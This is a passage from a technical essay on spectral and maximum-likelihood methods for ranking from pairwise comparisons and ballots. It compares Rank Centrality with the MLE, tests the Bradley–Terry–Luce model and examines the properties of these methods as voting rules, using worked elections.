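| 1 (Rank Centrality) | 0.444 | 0.389 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.436 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.404 | 0.438 | 0.158 |
| Limit (MLE) | 0.405 | 0.435 | 0.159 |

The two methods differ when some pairs play more games than others, because Luce Spectral Ranking uses win counts and Rank Centrality uses win fractions. Fang and colleagues say that the first round coincides with Rank Centrality, but don't mention this exception. Suppose player D has played E and F a hundred times each and split both series evenly, while E has beaten F in their only two games. Rank Centrality gives the 2–0 result the same weight as a 100–0 result and makes E five times as strong as F. Luce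 Spectral Ranking and the MLE both make E about 8 per cent stronger. Counts are the better choice for uneven schedules.

### The first simulations

Negahban and colleagues also included maximum likelihood and the Borda count in their simulations with 400 items, a dynamic range of 10 and about 60 opponents per item. They spaced the scores evenly on a logarithmic scale and averaged each result over 20 random data sets. In one test, they raised the number of games per pair from 1 to 100 and measured how many pairs each method put in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs with very different scores.

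Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had almost the same error, which shrank as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The Borda count, here the fraction of games won, stopped improving, as did the older Markov chains and Thomas Saaty's method, which takes the leading eigenvector of a table of observed odds.

The Borda count failed because some items happened to draw easier opponents, and more games against the same opponents can't correct that. By a rough calculation, the difference in opponents typically shifts a middling item's win fraction by about 2 percentage points, which is equivalent to an error of about 8 per cent in its score. If every item had met every other, the Borda count would have given the same order as maximum likelihood.

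Maximum likelihood's relative error was as close to the Cramér–Rao bound as Rank Centrality's. Negahban and colleagues concluded that "one cannot do better than Rank Centrality under the BTL model."

This conclusion was too strong. The relative error adds up squared errors in the raw scores, so the strongest items dominate it, and for those items the two methods are almost equally good. By the standard-error formulas from the last section, Rank Centrality's standard error in this simulation should be about 1.5 per cent larger than the MLE's for the strongest item and about 13 per cent larger for the weakest. A graph of the overall error would hardly show the difference between the methods.

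### Where Rank Centrality loses precision

Chen and colleagues, in *Partial recovery for top-k ranking*, worked out how much the difference matters for finding the top $K$ items. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the log-scores of the items ranked $K$ and $K+1$. When pairs are random and the dynamic range is fixed, maximum likelihood finds the exact top $K$ in large samples if

$$kd\,\delta^2 > 2V \left(\sqrt{\log K} + \sqrt{\log(n-K)}\right)^2$$

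by any fixed percentage. If $kd\,\delta^2$ is below this threshold by a fixed percentage, every method fails for some sets of scores. Rank Centrality has a threshold of the same form, but with a larger number $\bar V$ in place of $V$.

Both numbers describe the worst case for a given dynamic range. $V/(kd)$ is the variance of the estimated log-score of an item near the cut-off. When all scores are nearly equal, $V$ and $\bar V$ are both 4, which agrees with the rule of thumb that the standard error is about $2/\sqrt{kd}$. Evaluating the formulas for the top quarter of the items gives these values:

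| Dynamic range $b$ | $V$ (maximum likelihood) | $\bar V$ (Rank Centrality) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 66 | 4.5 |

With a dynamic range of 100, Rank Centrality can therefore need 4.5 times as many comparisons as maximum likelihood. In its worst case, nearly all of the top quarter are a hundred times as strong as the items competing for the last few places in it, and nearly all the other items are about as strong as those competitors. An item near the cut-off beats a very strong opponent only about once in 101 games, but each such win adds a hundred times as much to its score as a win over an equal, so a few lucky upsets can change its score a lot.

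Chen and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations of finding the top 50 of 200 items, with about 50 opponents per item and 20 games per pair. The scores had a dynamic range of about 22,000. Maximum likelihood did better in every arrangement of scores they tried, including scores drawn at random.

Chen and colleagues also explain why *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* had found almost no difference between the two methods. Its simulation used only two levels of scores. If the levels are far apart, both methods find the top items easily, and if they are close together, all the scores are nearly equal, so $V$ and $\bar V$ are nearly the same. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two levels, they also found nearly identical results.

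### A second round closes the gap

The remedy is to give less weight to comparisons that involve strong items. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, divide each result's contribution to the transition matrix by a chosen number. Any divisor that is the same for both items in a pair preserves detailed balance, so perfect data still give the true scores. The choice of divisor affects only the noise, and the variance is smallest when the divisor for $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $w_i + w_j$.

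Since the true scores are unknown, the method first runs the walk with equal weights, then uses the estimated scores to set the weights and runs it again. In large samples, the second set of scores has the same variance as the MLE.

For pairwise data, this is the same as stopping Maystre and Grossglauser's procedure after two rounds. It also removes most of the effect of lucky upsets. For an item with a score of 1, a win over an opponent with a score of 100 now adds 100/101, and a win over an equal adds 1/2. The upset now counts about twice as much as the win over an equal, instead of a hundred times as much.

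Weights also matter when the data are rankings. Maystre and Grossglauser simulated 64 full rankings of 1,024 items, cut them into shorter rankings, and compared several ways of estimating the scores. Breaking the rankings into pairs and treating the pairs as independent was considerably less precise than Luce Spectral Ranking, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the items that remain. Maximum likelihood applied to the rankings, rather than to pairs, was always the most precise.

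### Running times

Rank Centrality's speed advantage has probably shrunk since 2015, when Negahban and colleagues reported that it ran about ten times as fast as maximum likelihood. Their timings reflect the software as much as the methods. They compared MATLAB's eigenvector routine with a basic gradient method whose step size they had not tuned. A standard regression routine in the statistical language R was faster than the gradient method but still took about ten times as long as Rank Centrality.

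In the same year, Maystre and Grossglauser reported that their repeated rounds computed the MLE faster than competing algorithms on five real data sets. Newman, whose method came later, compared it only with Zermelo's, so these tests don't show whether Newman's method is faster than Rank Centrality.

One round of Newman's method and one step of Rank Centrality's walk both go through each compared pair about once, so the number of rounds can be roughly compared with the number of steps. In Newman's simulation with 1,000 players, the method took 12 rounds. For the three chess players with scores of 4, 2 and 1, Rank Centrality's walk needs about 14 steps to cut its initial error by a factor of a million. The walk needs more steps when the comparison graph is poorly connected.

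Newman notes that Newton's method, a general-purpose technique, is typically the fastest way to compute the MLE for small problems. But the time each step takes grows as $n^3$, so the method becomes impractical when there are many items.

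## What if the votes do not follow the model?

The guarantees so far assume that one set of scores applies to all voters and that comparisons are independent. Votes can violate these assumptions in three ways. Voters may belong to groups with different scores, majorities may form a cycle, and comparisons may be linked because they come from the same ballot.

### Three blocs of voters

Suppose an electorate has three equal blocs, and the voters in each bloc follow the BTL model exactly.

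| Bloc | Scores of A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 3, 1 | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 1, 9, 3 | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 3, 1, 9 | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| All voters | – | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The pooled majorities form a cycle. The odds around the cycle are 8/7 each, and their product is about 1.49. The product rule requires 1, so no single set of BTL scores fits, however many people vote.

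Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood both give each candidate a score of 1/3. A tie is the only sensible result, because the three candidates have exactly the same mix of supporters and opponents. But equal scores wrongly predict that the votes split evenly between every pair. They also don't match any voter's preferences, since every voter has a favourite with nine times the score of their least preferred candidate.

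The cycle can also occur when the blocs are unequal. If blocs 2 and 3 are the same size, it persists as long as bloc 1 makes up between 23 and 38 per cent of the electorate. At 40 per cent, A beats both rivals, though it beats C by only 51 to 49. Rank Centrality then gives A a score of 0.363, B 0.331 and C 0.306.

Pooling can also hide a division completely. If two equal blocs give three candidates scores of 9, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 9, every pair splits 50–50, and the pairwise totals fit the BTL model perfectly with three equal scores. The totals would be the same if no voter cared who won.

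Full ballots do show a difference. If voters are indifferent, each of the six possible orders appears on 16.7 per cent of ballots. If each bloc instead follows the Plackett–Luce model, A-B-C and C-B-A appear on 26.9 per cent each and the other four orders on 11.5 per cent each.

### Estimating the blocs

If we know which bloc each voter belongs to, we can run Rank Centrality separately in each. Otherwise we can fit a mixture model, which estimates the blocs and their scores together. With $\omega_h$ as bloc $h$'s share of the electorate and $w_i^{(h)}$ as the score it gives candidate $i$,

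$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_h \omega_h\, \frac{w_i^{(h)}}{w_i^{(h)} + w_j^{(h)}}.$$

A computer usually fits a model with separate scores for each bloc of voters by alternating between two steps. It estimates how likely each voter is to belong to each bloc, then re-estimates each bloc's scores with the voters weighted by those probabilities. Fang and colleagues describe a spectral version that uses these weights in the transition matrix.

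With few candidates, different combinations of blocs can produce the same data. Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016 that full rankings of three candidates cannot determine even a two-bloc Plackett–Luce mixture, whereas rankings of four can. In the polarised example above, we can therefore tell from the ballots that one set of scores is not enough, but not what the two blocs are.

Ireland is a good place to look for blocs because its voters rank the candidates. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *Exploring Voting Blocs Within the Irish Electorate*, fitted mixture models to eight opinion polls from the six weeks before the 1997 presidential election, and to the Dublin West ballots from the 2002 general election, in which almost 30,000 voters ranked up to nine candidates. Their model extends Plackett–Luce by letting voters take less care over their lower preferences than over their first. They found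 distinct blocs in Dublin West, which differed in party, ideology and the kind of candidate they favoured. A model with a single score per candidate would average over these differences.

### What the random walk measures without the model

Even when the BTL model is false, Rank Centrality's scores approach the stationary distribution of the walk defined by the true win probabilities as comparisons accumulate. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) proves error bounds for this limit without assuming BTL.

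When the votes do not follow the model, the scores estimate a balance in which the flow into each candidate equals the flow out, but the ratio of two scores no longer gives the odds between the two candidates.

In the three-bloc example, these totals balance, but the flows between pairs don't cancel. At each step, 8 of every 90 tokens move from A to C and 7 move from C to A. The same surplus runs from C to B and from B to A, so tokens keep circulating among the three candidates, which their equal scores cannot show. Makur and Singh prove that the flows cancel for every pair if and only if the win probabilities follow the BTL model.

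Even when the votes do not follow the BTL model, the ratio between any two scores is limited. If voters compare every pair of candidates and no candidate beats another by odds of more than 4 to 1, Makur and Singh's bound implies that no score is more than 16 times another. Under the BTL model, the limit would be 4.

### When the order survives

A model can give the wrong probabilities and still rank the candidates correctly. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) asked in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* which methods converge to an optimal ranking as independent comparisons accumulate. When the pairwise majorities contain no cycle, an optimal ranking agrees with all of them.

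"A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data" (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) proves that Rank Centrality and a least-squares method converge to an optimal ranking under the BTL model. The Borda count and maximum likelihood converge under a weaker "low-noise" condition, which requires that if $i$ beats $j$ more than half the time, $i$ also has a higher average win probability against the whole field than $j$. The paper also proposes an algorithm based on the support vector machine, a classification technique, that converges under a still weaker condition.

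Rajkumar and Agarwal found the result for maximum likelihood surprising, since that method assumes the BTL model. It is less surprising when all pairs are compared equally often, because maximum likelihood then gives the same order as the Borda count, and the low-noise condition is that this order agrees with the majorities.

Rank Centrality can fail even when the low-noise condition holds. Suppose C beats A 90 per cent of the time, C beats B 85 per cent of the time, and A beats B 54 per cent of the time. The majorities give the order C, A, B, as do the average win probabilities of 0.875 for C, 0.32 for A and 0.305 for B. But Rank Centrality's scores are 0.778 for C, 0.118 for B and 0.104 for A. It puts B ahead of A because B beats C slightly more often than A does, and a win over C counts about seven times as much as a win over A or B. More data won't correct this, since these scores are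 calculated from the exact win probabilities.

The example violates strong stochastic transitivity. C beats A 90 per cent of the time and A is the favourite against B, so C should beat B at least 90 per cent of the time. When strong stochastic transitivity does hold and all pairs meet equally often, Rank Centrality gets the order right even if the BTL formula is wrong. To see why, let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that $i$ beats $k$, and add to the balance equation an imaginary even match of each candidate against itself, so that $p_{ii} = 1/2$:

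$$\pi_i \sum_k p_{ki} = \sum_k \pi_k\, p_{ik}.$$

If $i$ is favoured to beat $j$, strong stochastic transitivity implies that $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against every opponent. So the right-hand side is larger for $i$ than for $j$, and the sum multiplying the score on the left is smaller. Both differences make $\pi_i$ larger than $\pi_j$.

This is the best defence of using Rank Centrality when the model is only roughly true. It applies to many other models in which the stronger side's chance of winning grows with its lead in strength, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

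The defence depends on a complete schedule. Suppose four players follow the Thurstone–Mosteller model and only three pairs meet. A beats E 97.7 per cent of the time, D beats F 85.3 per cent of the time, and F beats E 85.3 per cent of the time. Under that model, D is slightly stronger than A and would beat A 54 per cent of the time. But Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood multiply the odds along the chain from D to E, which makes D about 34 times as strong as E, while A is about 43 times as strong. They rank A above D because the BTL formula treats A's one big lead over E as larger than the two smaller leads between D and E combined, whereas Thurstone–Mosteller treats it as slightly smaller.

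With many candidates, the order of a close pair can also depend on the ranking method. Makur and Singh construct tables of win probabilities in which Rank Centrality and the Borda count disagree about two candidates, even though the typical departure from BTL shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of candidates. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect shrinks at the same rate. The choice of method can therefore decide which of two candidates ranks higher even when a test has trouble rejecting BTL.

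### How well real comparisons fit

To test the BTL model, Makur and Singh first calculate Rank Centrality's scores, then measure how far the observed results are from those the scores predict. They reject the model if the total discrepancy is larger than in 95 per cent of datasets simulated from BTL. They also tried setting the threshold by finding cycles of results in the real data and reversing them. Under BTL a cycle is exactly as probable as its reverse, so the reversals leave the distribution of the data unchanged if the model is true, but remove the misfit if it is false.

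Makur and Singh tested one-day international cricket results for eight teams between 1999 and 2017. The discrepancy exceeded the threshold for most of the periods they tried, which means the data failed the test. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which BTL leaves out. Results for fifteen American football teams between 2001 and 2016 fit the model much better over short periods than over long ones. That makes sense, because a team's strength changes over the years and the model gives it only one score.

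Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, found the same pattern for twelve basketball teams. They also tested votes on the answers of language models, fitting the scores on a random half of the votes and measuring the discrepancy on the other half. The discrepancy exceeded the threshold in about 10 per cent of such splits for small groups of models, and in about 60 per cent for 21 models. If BTL held, one would expect 5 per cent. The test used the order in which the answers appeared, so a tendency to favour the first answer would also count as misfit.

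These rejections show that BTL is not exactly true, but the order can still be right. Transitivity matters more for the order than an exact fit to BTL, and home advantage and changing strength can break the BTL formula without producing a cycle.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$ beats $k$ at least half the time, so the majorities contain no cycle. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhang and Chen argued in 2025 that the strong version may fail in some real applications, and proposed a ranking method that relies only on the weak one. Weak transitivity would be little help to Rank Centrality, since the example with C, A and B satisfies it.

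Strong cycles seem to be uncommon. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which fitted data from elections, a video game and joke ratings with models that allow cycles, notes that large amounts of intransitivity are rare in pairwise competitions. There are exceptions. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) applied a model that does not assume any form of transitivity to professional tennis and the video game StarCraft II. They report that it performs better where results are intransitive and still performs well where they are largely transitive.

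The usual tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that passing such a test is not evidence that transitivity holds, because there may be too little data to reject it. In the three-bloc electorate, for example, a 53.3 per cent majority based on 900 independent comparisons per pair is still only two standard errors from an even split.

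Toyoda therefore starts from the opposite assumption, that transitivity fails, and rejects it only if the data are far enough from every possible cycle. At the 5 per cent level, the test statistic has to exceed 4.23.

In the election with twenty voters, the nearest cycle would need A to at least tie with C. C's 12–8 win is very weak evidence against that, with a statistic of only 0.8. If a different group of voters had judged each pair and the votes had split in the same proportions, it would have taken about 105 votes per pair to establish that the majorities are transitive.

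### One ballot, many comparisons

Toyoda's test, the tests of BTL and the standard errors given earlier all assume independent comparisons. Ballots violate this assumption because a ranking of $m$ candidates contains $m(m-1)/2$ linked pairwise results, or 45 for ten candidates. If the candidates are equally popular, a ballot that puts A above B also puts A above C with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, because A is then more likely to rank high.

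For a single pair this does no harm, since each ballot contributes one result. The trouble starts when a score combines results against several rivals. With equally popular candidates, the number of rivals that A beats on one ballot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $m-1$, so its variance is $(m^2-1)/12$. For $m-1$ independent even matches, the variance would be $(m-1)/4$. The correct variance is larger by a factor of

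$$\frac{m+1}{3}.$$

Error bars that ignore the links between results on the same ballot are therefore too narrow. With three candidates, the correct standard error is about 15 per cent larger than the usual formula gives, and with ten candidates it is 1.9 times as large. The 45 results on a ten-candidate ballot give about as much information as 12 independent comparisons.

The factor changes when some candidates are much more popular than others. A bootstrap is safer. It draws whole ballots at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then recalculates the scores. Repeating this many times shows how much the scores vary. Drawing whole ballots keeps the comparisons from each ballot together, and the method works even if voters belong to blocs, provided the voters are a random sample.

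### Breaking ballots into pairs

Linked comparisons make the error bars wrong, but not necessarily the scores. Turning rankings into pairwise results is called rank-breaking, and whether it gives correct scores in the long run depends on which pairs it keeps. The table shows the win fractions that four kinds of rank-breaking produce when an unlimited number of ballots follow the Plackett–Luce model with scores of 4, 2 and 1 for P, Q and R.

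| Pairs kept from each ballot | P over Q | Q over R | P over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| First choice over each other candidate | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.733 |
| Each other candidate over the last | 0.732 | 0.681 | 0.853 |

The first two rows match the BTL probabilities, so Rank Centrality recovers the true scores from them. Keeping only neighbours gives scores of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18 instead of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and collecting more ballots will not remove the error.

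The difference arises because the Plackett–Luce model fills each place from the candidates who remain, so pairing the chosen candidate with each of the others remaining gives the right odds. Keeping only neighbours discards a pair whenever a third candidate finishes between the two, and how often that happens depends on which of the two finishes higher. For example, Q finishes between P and R 48 per cent of the time when P is above R, but only 24 per cent of the time when R is above P.

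Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which kinds of breaking are consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the true scores as ballots accumulate. Keeping all pairs is consistent, and the equations to solve are then the same as Rank Centrality's balance equations. Keeping only neighbouring pairs is not consistent.

The same reasoning covers voters who rank only their top few candidates. One can count each listed candidate as beating everyone below, including the unlisted candidates, but should leave out pairs of unlisted candidates, because counting them as ties would pull their scores together. All of this assumes that every voter ranks candidates according to a Plackett–Luce model with the same scores. With the three blocs, keeping all pairs still gives the correct pooled majorities of 53.3 per cent, but there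 are no common scores for the estimates to approach.

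## How does Rank Centrality behave as a voting rule?

When every voter ranks every candidate, Rank Centrality can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, even if most voters rank that candidate first. But it never elects a candidate who loses every one-on-one comparison, and moving a candidate up on a ballot never lowers that candidate's rank. These properties follow from how the method counts ballots, so they hold whether or not the BTL model describes the voters.

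### Convergence voting

Bana and colleagues designed convergence voting as a rule for elections. It gives the same scores as Rank Centrality on complete ballots. They justify convergence voting with two imaginary processes.

In the first, voters move support between candidates in rounds. All candidates start with equal support. In each round, every voter controls an equal part of each candidate's support and divides that part into equal portions, one for each other candidate. The voter moves a portion to the other candidate if they prefer that candidate, and otherwise leaves it in place. In the election with twenty voters, a voter with the ballot B-C-A controls a twentieth of each candidate's support. This voter moves half of A's part to B and half to C, moves half of C's part to B, and leaves B's part alone. After many rounds the totals settle, and each candidate's score is their share of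 the total support.

The second process starts with a random candidate as the tentative winner. Each round, a challenger and one voter are picked at random. If the voter prefers the challenger, the challenger becomes the tentative winner. A candidate's score is the long-run share of rounds they spend as tentative winner. Hamilton and colleagues describe the same process at pub pool tables, where the winner stays on to play the next opponent. If the matches follow the BTL model and the next opponent is random, each player's time as champion is proportional to their strength.

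The negotiation interpretation depends heavily on the assumption that voters move support in equal portions. Bana and colleagues note that if voters instead moved all the support they control to their favourite, each candidate's score would be their share of first-place votes. The ballots cannot show in which of these ways voters would negotiate.

Bana and colleagues also suggest that a parliament could divide its seats in proportion to the scores. With two parties this works well, since a party that 60 per cent of voters prefer gets 60 per cent of the seats. But a party can gain seats by splitting in two. Suppose its supporters rank the two halves first and second, everyone else ranks them second and third, and the halves are equally popular. Each half still beats the other party by 60 to 40, so the scores are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and the two halves together get 75 per cent of the seats.

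### Partial ballots and fair bets

When some voters leave out some comparisons, convergence voting and Rank Centrality differ, because convergence voting uses counts instead of fractions. If $n_{ij}$ voters prefer $j$ to $i$, its scores satisfy

$$\pi_i \sum_j n_{ij} = \sum_j \pi_j\, n_{ji}.$$

The first round of Luce Spectral Ranking also solves this equation, as does an older method called fair bets, which Henry Daniels proposed in 1969 and John Moon and Norman Pullman proposed in 1970.

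Slutzki and Volij (2002) explain the name in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*. A bet on a player pays the opponent's score each time the player wins and costs the player's own score each time the player loses. The scores are fair if every bet breaks even. In the election with twenty voters, the fair scores of A, B and C are in the ratio 39 to 95 to 89. B beats A on 16 ballots and C on 9, so a bet on B earns 16 × 39 + 9 × 89 = 1,425. B also loses 15 comparisons, which costs 15 × 95 = 1,425.

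Slutzki and Volij prove that fair bets is the only method that meets three requirements:

- If all players have the same number of wins and the same number of losses, they get equal scores.
- If those equally scored players then play extra games and split them evenly, the scores stay equal.
- If one player's losses to every opponent are multiplied by some number, that player's score is divided by the same number relative to everyone else's.

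The proof is a good argument for fair bets in tournaments with uneven schedules. It is less relevant to elections with complete ballots, where a candidate with more losses always has fewer wins. The third requirement then never applies, and the Borda count also meets the other two.

Suppose that only five of the twenty voters compare A with B, and that they favour B by 4–1. C still beats A by 12–8 and B by 11–9. Rank Centrality uses fractions, so it treats 4–1 like 16–4. Its scores don't change, and B still wins. Convergence voting uses counts, and gives C 0.401, B 0.375 and A 0.224. Bana and colleagues consider this more sensible, because a handful of voters should not outweigh C's majorities over both rivals.

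Both methods can give a single voter a great deal of influence. Suppose half the electorate compares only A with B, the other half compares only C with D, and one more voter says only that A is better than C. The token can then move from C to A but never back, so A and B share the whole score and C and D get zero. Bana and colleagues suggest ignoring pairs that too few voters have compared, or treating unlisted candidates as tied for last place.

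Negahban and colleagues tested stability using a *Washington Post* online poll about 67 political figures and institutions. From December 2010 to January 2011, the newspaper asked who had had the worst year in Washington and showed each participant a series of random pairs, so a "win" meant a worse year. When they deleted pairs, the rankings from Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood moved less than the Borda ranking. This makes sense because an item's fraction of wins depends on which opponents remain. But because the poll collected votes as separate comparisons, someone who answered fifty questions contributed fifty times as many results as someone who answered one, and neither counts nor fractions of wins correct for that.

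### Two elections

The rest of this section assumes complete ballots, so convergence voting and Rank Centrality agree. The first election is the one with 20 voters. The second has 25 voters. Fifteen vote C-B-A, 4 vote B-C-A and 6 vote B-A-C, so C beats B by 15–10 and A by 19–6, and B beats A by 25–0. C is the Condorcet winner in both elections.

| Election and method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
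| 20 voters, Borda count | 12 | 25 | 23 | B |
| 20 voters, maximum likelihood | 0.176 | 0.441 | 0.383 | B |
| 20 voters, Rank Centrality | 0.175 | 0.426 | 0.399 | B |
| 25 voters, Borda count | 6 | 35 | 34 | B |
| 25 voters, maximum likelihood | 0.064 | 0.484 | 0.453 | B |
| 25 voters, Rank Centrality | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.493 | C |

Slutzki and Volij give a formula for the scores that is easy to use by hand when there are three candidates. If $[XY]$ is the number of ballots that rank X above Y, B's score is proportional to

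$$[BA][BC] + [BA][AC] + [BC][CA].$$

The first product combines B's wins over both rivals. Each of the other two combines B's wins over one rival with that rival's wins over the other. In the first election, B's sum is 16 × 9 + 16 × 8 + 9 × 12 = 380. The sums for C and A are 356 and 156. Dividing each sum by the total of 892 gives the scores in the table.

The formula also leads to a simple rule for the order. On complete ballots, $[XY]$ and $[YX]$ add up to the number of voters. Using this to simplify the difference between B's sum and C's leaves

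$$2\big([BA][BC] - [CA][CB]\big).$$

Rank Centrality therefore ranks three candidates by the product of their pairwise wins, whereas the Borda count ranks them by the sum. In the first election, the products are 16 × 9 = 144 for B and 12 × 11 = 132 for C. In the second, they are 25 × 10 = 250 for B and 19 × 15 = 285 for C.

Two numbers with a given sum have a larger product when they are closer together. Rank Centrality therefore favours candidates who do reasonably well against both rivals, and B's 25–0 win over A is worth less than it is under Borda. This fits Bana and colleagues' description of their rule as lying between Borda and majority-based methods. With four or more candidates, the product does not always give the right order.

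The rule can also fail to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first. If three voters rank the candidates C-A-B and two rank them A-B-C, the products are 5 × 2 = 10 for A and 3 × 3 = 9 for C. A wins with a score of 0.464 to C's 0.429, although three of the five voters put C first.

### Third candidates

B wins the first election, but if A withdraws, C wins by beating B 11–9. Rank Centrality therefore fails independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. This requirement is one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

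Bana and colleagues defend this result. When only B and C are running, the ballots show how many voters prefer each but not how strongly. Adding A gives some evidence of strength. Of the nine voters who prefer B to C, four put A between them, while none of the eleven who prefer C to B do so, which may mean that B's supporters care more.

This is plausible, but it depends on who the third candidate is. A voter can rank A between B and C because they think B is far better than C, or because A's views lie between B's and C's, even if those are very similar. If a different third candidate had run, voters with the same opinions of B and C might have shown no gap between them. Maximum likelihood and the Borda count have the same weakness, and they make the same choice on these ballots.

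Rank Centrality satisfies the Pareto condition, in the sense that if every ballot ranks A above B, A scores at least as high as B. Any ballot that ranks B above a third candidate also ranks A above that candidate, so A does at least as well as B against everyone, and the balance of flows then gives A at least as high a score. Bana and colleagues state that A's score is strictly higher, but if every ballot reads C-A-B, A and B tie at zero because the token never leaves C.

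### Candidates who lose every comparison

A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses to every other candidate by a majority. Electing one would be hard to defend, but first-place voting can do so when several similar candidates split the majority's votes. The balance of flows shows that Rank Centrality never elects a Condorcet loser.

Suppose $m$ voters rank $n$ candidates, and candidate $L$ loses every comparison. The flows into and out of $L$ are equal:

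$$\pi_L \sum_j n_{Lj} = \sum_j \pi_j\, n_{jL}.$$

Each $n_{Lj}$ on the left is greater than $m/2$, because most voters prefer $j$ to $L$. Each $n_{jL}$ on the right is less than $m/2$. If $\pi_L$ is positive, it follows that

$$\pi_L (n-1)\,\frac{m}{2} < (1-\pi_L)\,\frac{m}{2},$$

and so $\pi_L < 1/n$. The scores of all $n$ candidates average $1/n$, so somebody else has a higher score than $L$.

With the inequalities reversed, the same argument shows that a Condorcet winner always scores more than $1/n$, so Rank Centrality can't rank them last, though it may not elect them.

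### Moving a candidate up

Bana and colleagues write that their method "is not monotonic", meaning that it fails what economists call Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires a winner to keep winning as long as, on every ballot, the candidates ranked below the winner stay below, no matter what else changes. It is much more demanding than the monotonicity most readers would have in mind, which requires only that a candidate can't lose by gaining support.

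In the example, the four voters who cast B-A-C in the first election switch to B-C-A, so C now beats A by 16–4 instead of 12–8. The products become 144 for B and 176 for C. C wins because it gained support against A, even though no voter changed B's position.

Very few voting rules meet Maskin's condition. Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, with at least three candidates, a rule that always picks one winner and under which any candidate can win meets the condition only if a single voter dictates the result.

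Rank Centrality is monotonic in the ordinary sense that moving a candidate up, without changing the order of the others, never hurts that candidate. The proof uses the standard fact that, in a random walk with one stationary distribution, the ratio $\pi_Y/\pi_X$ is the average number of steps the token takes at Y between consecutive steps at X. In the first election, the token takes an average of 95/39, or about 2.4, steps at B between consecutive steps at A.

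Now suppose that one voter moves X up a place, past Y. This changes the walk in two ways:

- A token at X becomes less likely to move to Y, and more likely to stay at X.
- A token at Y becomes more likely to move to X, and less likely to stay at Y.

All other probabilities stay the same. The token therefore leaves X less often, and after leaving it can only return sooner. It can't spend more time at any other candidate between steps at X, so none of the ratios $\pi_Y/\pi_X$ can rise, which means X's score can't fall relative to any other candidate's. Moving X up several places is a series of such changes, so the same holds for any improvement in X's position.

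### Reversed ballots and merged districts

If every voter reversed their ballot, one would expect the final ranking to reverse too. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) notes that fair bets violates this condition, called inversion, while maximum likelihood satisfies it.

In the second election, for example, Rank Centrality ranks the candidates C, B, A. Reversing all the ballots gives scores of 0.776 for A, 0.157 for C and 0.067 for B. C is ahead of B both times, even though every voter has swapped the two.

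Because the method weights only wins by the opponent's score, swapping wins and losses changes which results are weighted. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) discusses a counterpart called dual fair bets, whose axioms differ only in one property, which specifies how scores respond to wins instead of losses. It is hard to see why an election should treat wins and losses differently, and this seems to be the rule's weakest point methodologically.

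Merging two groups of voters can also produce a surprise. Consider two districts with ten voters each:

| Ballot | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C-B-A | 6 | 0 |
| B-A-C | 3 | 0 |
| B-C-A | 1 | 2 |
| A-B-C | 0 | 5 |
| C-A-B | 0 | 3 |

In District 1, C's product is 7 × 6 = 42 and B's is 10 × 4 = 40. In District 2, C's is 5 × 3 = 15 and B's is 2 × 7 = 14, so C ranks above B in both districts. When the districts count their votes together, B's product is 12 × 11 = 132 and C's is 12 × 9 = 108, so B ranks above C and wins.

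The Borda count can't do this, because its totals add up across districts. Maximum likelihood can't either when ballots are complete, because it then gives the Borda order.

Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia studied such conditions for maximum likelihood in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020). Their results cover the BTL model and a large class of similar models, and hold even when some pairs are compared more often than others. They prove that maximum likelihood satisfies a Pareto condition and a strong form of monotonicity. However, it can depart from the majorities even when they form a consistent ranking. In the first election, for example, the majorities give C, B, A, but maximum likelihood gives B, C, A.

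Maximum likelihood also fails the condition about merged data when the numbers of comparisons are uneven. Suppose A and B have each been compared only with C. In one data set, A beats C 90–10 and B beats C 10–1, so B's record is slightly better. In another, A loses to C 1–10 and B loses to C 15–100, so B's is again better. In the combined data, A has beaten C 91–20 and B has lost to C 25–101, which puts A far ahead. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can affect Rank Centrality too.

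For complete ballots, these properties favour maximum likelihood, because both methods satisfy Pareto and monotonicity but only maximum likelihood also satisfies reversal and merging. Rank Centrality's advantage in the cases here is that it gives weak candidates less influence.

### Burying a rival

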